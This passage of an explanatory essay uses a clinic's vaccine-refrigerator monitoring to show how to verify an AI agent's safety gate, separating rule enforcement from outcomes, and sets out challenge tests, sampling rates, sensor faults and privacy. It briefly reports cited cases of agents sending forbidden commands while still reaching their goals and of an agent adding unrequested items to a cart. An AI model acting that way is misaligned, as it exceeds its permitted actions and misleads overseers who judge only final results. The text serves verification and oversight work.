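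On 4 March, every setpoint was permitted, but the logger read 9.1 °C for 47 minutes. The true temperature was at least 8.8 °C, so the outcome claim is false, although the enforcement claim is still supported. Whether the doses still work is a separate question that depends on how much warmth each vaccine tolerates. Staff should set the doses aside until they know.

On another day, the highest reading was 7.9 °C. The true temperature was between 7.6 and 8.2 °C, so the verdict is unknown, although simply comparing the reading with 8 °C would have given a pass. More frequent readings wouldn't help if this logger always reads slightly low. The clinic could use a more accurate instrument or run the refrigerator closer to 5 °C, where small errors don't affect the verdict.

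On a third day, the logger has a three-hour gap, with readings of 5 °C before and after it. The outcome is unknown because the refrigerator could have warmed up and cooled down again. If the logger kept measuring but lost its connection, its stored minimum and maximum may show whether the refrigerator warmed up. *Temperature Monitoring Equipment*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommends having a backup device and using loggers that display both values.

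To investigate the 47 minutes, the clinic should first compare the logger with that backup. If they agree, someone may have left the door open, or a fan may have failed. A setpoint of 7 °C could also be legal but unsafe if the refrigerator's temperature swings two degrees either way. Or the agent's own sensor may be in the wrong place. CDC warns that a device near a vent, wall or door may not show the vaccines' temperature.

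Suppose the agent's sensor was beside the cold-air vent and read 5 °C throughout. The clinic could move the sensor or give the agent the logger's readings. Moving the sensor keeps the agent's measurements separate from the logger's. If the agent used the logger's readings, an error in the logger would mislead both the agent and the people checking it, so the clinic would need another logger for the check. Either way, the clinic has to test the new arrangement, because the earlier readings came from the old one.

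For *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012), inspectors from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General independently monitored the vaccine refrigerators and freezers of 45 providers for two weeks. The vaccine storage involved no AI. Most of the temperatures were within the required ranges, but at 76 per cent of providers, vaccines spent at least five hours in total at the wrong temperature.

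Five hours is 1.5 per cent of two weeks. A decision rule that accepted any unit with 98 per cent of its readings in range could therefore have passed some of these stores. The providers came from the five regional programmes that ordered the most vaccine, so the 76 per cent may not apply to the whole country.

### How often to measure

The clinic could time the 47-minute excursion because its logger took a reading every minute. CDC recommends loggers that can record at least every 30 minutes. With half-hourly readings, a 20-minute excursion is visible only if a reading happens to fall within it. If the excursion is equally likely to start at any moment between readings, the chance of catching it is

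20 / 30 = 2/3.

One in three such excursions would go unrecorded. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Vaccine Thermometer Guide 2025* (2025) recommends readings every 15 minutes, which would catch every 20-minute excursion. Those readings would still give a poor measure of an excursion's length, because a single high reading between two normal ones could reflect anything from a few seconds to almost half an hour. A clinic with a limit on excursion length needs more frequent readings.

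The two-thirds figure is also wrong if the refrigerator's temperature cycle is synchronized with the logger's readings. Suppose a defrost cycle warms the cabinet from ten past to half past every hour, ending just before the half-hour reading. A logger that reads on the hour and half-hour will miss it every time. Varying the reading times slightly would solve this.

Many vaccine loggers have a *buffered probe*, which sits in a small container of liquid or another material. Like a vial of vaccine, it warms slowly, so opening the door briefly doesn't cause a false alarm. It also responds late to real changes, so the time window for matching commands with effects has to allow for that delay. The outcome claim should specify whether it concerns the air or the vaccine, since air can exceed 8 °C for a few minutes while the vials stay cold.

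### Four combinations

Once both claims have a definite verdict, there are four possible combinations.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | The rule may be adequate, or nothing tested it. Check how close the process came to its limits. | The rule or its data was inadequate, or the cause lay outside the rule's scope. Find out which and revise the safety case. |
| Rule broken | Enforcement failed without harm. Fix it, then consider whether the rule is too strict. | Enforcement failed and may have caused the harm. Check whether following the rule would have prevented it. |

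The vaccine store followed its rule on 4 March and still had a bad outcome. To produce the same combination deliberately, He and Yu gave their gate an overly permissive policy, and the gate authorised an undesirable change. Enforcing that policy more strictly would not have prevented the change, because the policy allowed it.

The agent may also have done nothing wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores an agent's process separately from its outcome, so an agent can receive a full process score and still fail the task because of something outside its control. If a power cut warms the refrigerator, retraining the agent won't help, but the clinic still has to record a bad outcome.

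Rule violations are easy to overlook when the outcome is good. In the simulated trials by Li and colleagues, a reproduction of Mansoor and colleagues' method sent 14 forbidden commands but still reached the physical goal in every condition meant to end in completion. An evaluator who looked only at the final state would have missed the forbidden commands. Outcome claims should also cover unwanted side effects. In one example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an agent asked to compare shipping costs also put the product in the shopping cart.

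The rule can be broken and the outcome can be bad without one causing the other. Suppose someone uses a maintenance login to set the refrigerator to 1 °C, and the vaccines freeze. If the thermostat had already failed and would have frozen them anyway, blocking the login would not have saved them, and the clinic would need to fix both the login access and the thermostat.

### Did the gate make a difference?

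A good outcome doesn't prove that enforcement caused it. The refrigerator may have stayed cold because its thermostat works well and the agent never proposed anything dangerous. If the clinic used to average two excursions a year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of having none in the next six months even if the gate does nothing, assuming excursions are independent. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robots, notes that success can also be accidental, as when an object reaches its destination through an unplanned contact even though the robot reports that its grasp failed.

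The comparison can start with the gate's refusals. A gate with no refusals blocked nothing, although an agent that had access to the limits may have stayed within them. If the gate refused a setpoint of 12 °C, the clinic can try that setting on an empty refrigerator and measure how warm it gets. Randomly assigning gates to only some stores would give stronger evidence of the gate's effect, but it would be slow when excursions are rare and would be hard to justify where the stock is valuable.

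*Challenge tests* are a faster way to test enforcement. A tester sends forbidden commands to a target where they can do no harm. When He and Yu sent unauthorised and altered requests to a gateway connected to a mock target, the gateway rejected them before using up any permission.

The clinic could test the gate on a spare refrigerator filled with bottles of water. A tester would request 12 °C, change an approved 5 °C command to 15 °C on its way to the refrigerator, reuse an old approval and try the maintenance login. The clinic should use the setpoint recorder to confirm that nothing changed, because the gate's "refused" message is part of what it is testing. The tester should also send some permitted commands, since a gate that refused everything would otherwise pass.

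The test itself needs checking, for example by running it once with the gate switched off to confirm that the recorder detects a violation. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues made their software treat "unknown" as a pass. It then allowed hazardous actions in up to 48 of 200 runs, while the correct version allowed none. When they removed the check on actual effects in another test, all four hazardous cases designed for that check got through.

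If the gate refuses 60 forbidden commands out of 60, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on its failure rate for commands like those. This result supports only the enforcement claim. The gate in the vaccine example could pass all these tests and still allow the excursion on 4 March, which involved no forbidden setpoint. The clinic should test the measurements too, for example by putting an ice pack beside the agent's sensor while the water bottles warm up, and checking whether the independent logger raises an alarm.

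### Sensor faults and missing data

A faulty logger can produce a false mismatch or conceal a real one. CDC recommends calibrating loggers every two to three years, or on the manufacturer's schedule, because they can drift, and checking them after a fall or other possible damage. NIST (2023) tested forty commercial loggers and found that typical use by vaccine providers had little effect on their calibration. In many clinics, poor placement may therefore be a bigger risk than gradual drift.

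Two loggers that are each accurate to 0.3 °C should not differ by more than 0.6 °C when they measure the same spot. A larger difference means at least one is wrong, and a third logger can help identify which. Agreement doesn't rule out an error they share, such as one caused by a faulty calibration reference. A completely flat reading is also suspect, because the temperature in most refrigerators rises and falls as the compressor switches on and off.

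Relying on independent measurements also causes delays. Wang and colleagues simulated a system that needed four observations before it could accept a design. When each observation had a 20 per cent chance of being temporarily missing, the system delayed 55.5 per cent of the acceptable designs. When a failure in one service removed several observations together, it delayed 17 or 22 per cent, depending on the service. All the delayed designs passed once the data returned.

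A similar delay at a clinic could mean sending patients home without a vaccination. Using fewer but more reliable instruments would reduce these delays without treating missing data as a pass.

Frequent readings also need more storage. Oregon recommends memory for at least 4,000 readings, which lasts about six weeks at 15-minute intervals but less than three days at one-minute intervals. A clinic that wants the shorter interval will probably need automatic downloads. If permanent independent measurement is too expensive, a two-week audit like the one by the HHS Office of Inspector General can reveal problems, although it may miss those that occur only in summer.

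### Privacy and delayed outcomes

Measuring outcomes for people often means linking private records. To find out whether a vaccine protected a child, someone has to link the refrigerator's log to the vaccine batch and the child's medical history. *Actions with Receipts* offers a useful pattern from software testing. Its evaluator matches records by an opaque identifier, and only after the run, so the process under test never has access to the correct answers.

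A health authority could do the matching the same way and give the clinic only totals. It would have to combine results from small clinics, because a total of one might identify a child. Wang and colleagues propose a similar restriction for confidential engineering data. Software could use the data in a calculation but release only specified results, such as a maximum temperature.

Some outcomes appear long after the action. A child who receives a measles vaccine weakened by poor storage may not encounter the virus for ten years. By then the provider may have discarded the temperature log, since the US programme that the HHS inspectors examined required providers to keep it for only three years. Even with the log, one case would be weak evidence, because some children catch measles after a full-strength dose and others never encounter the virus.

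Until there are enough cases to compare, the clinic has to rely on a surrogate outcome, such as the temperature history and perhaps a laboratory test of the doses' strength. In the meantime, it should record the children's protection as unknown. The clinic should also keep its records, including the software versions and the logger's calibration certificates, for as long as the harm could take to appear. Without the certificates, nobody could later tell whether a reading of 7.6 °C meant the actual temperature was within the limit.
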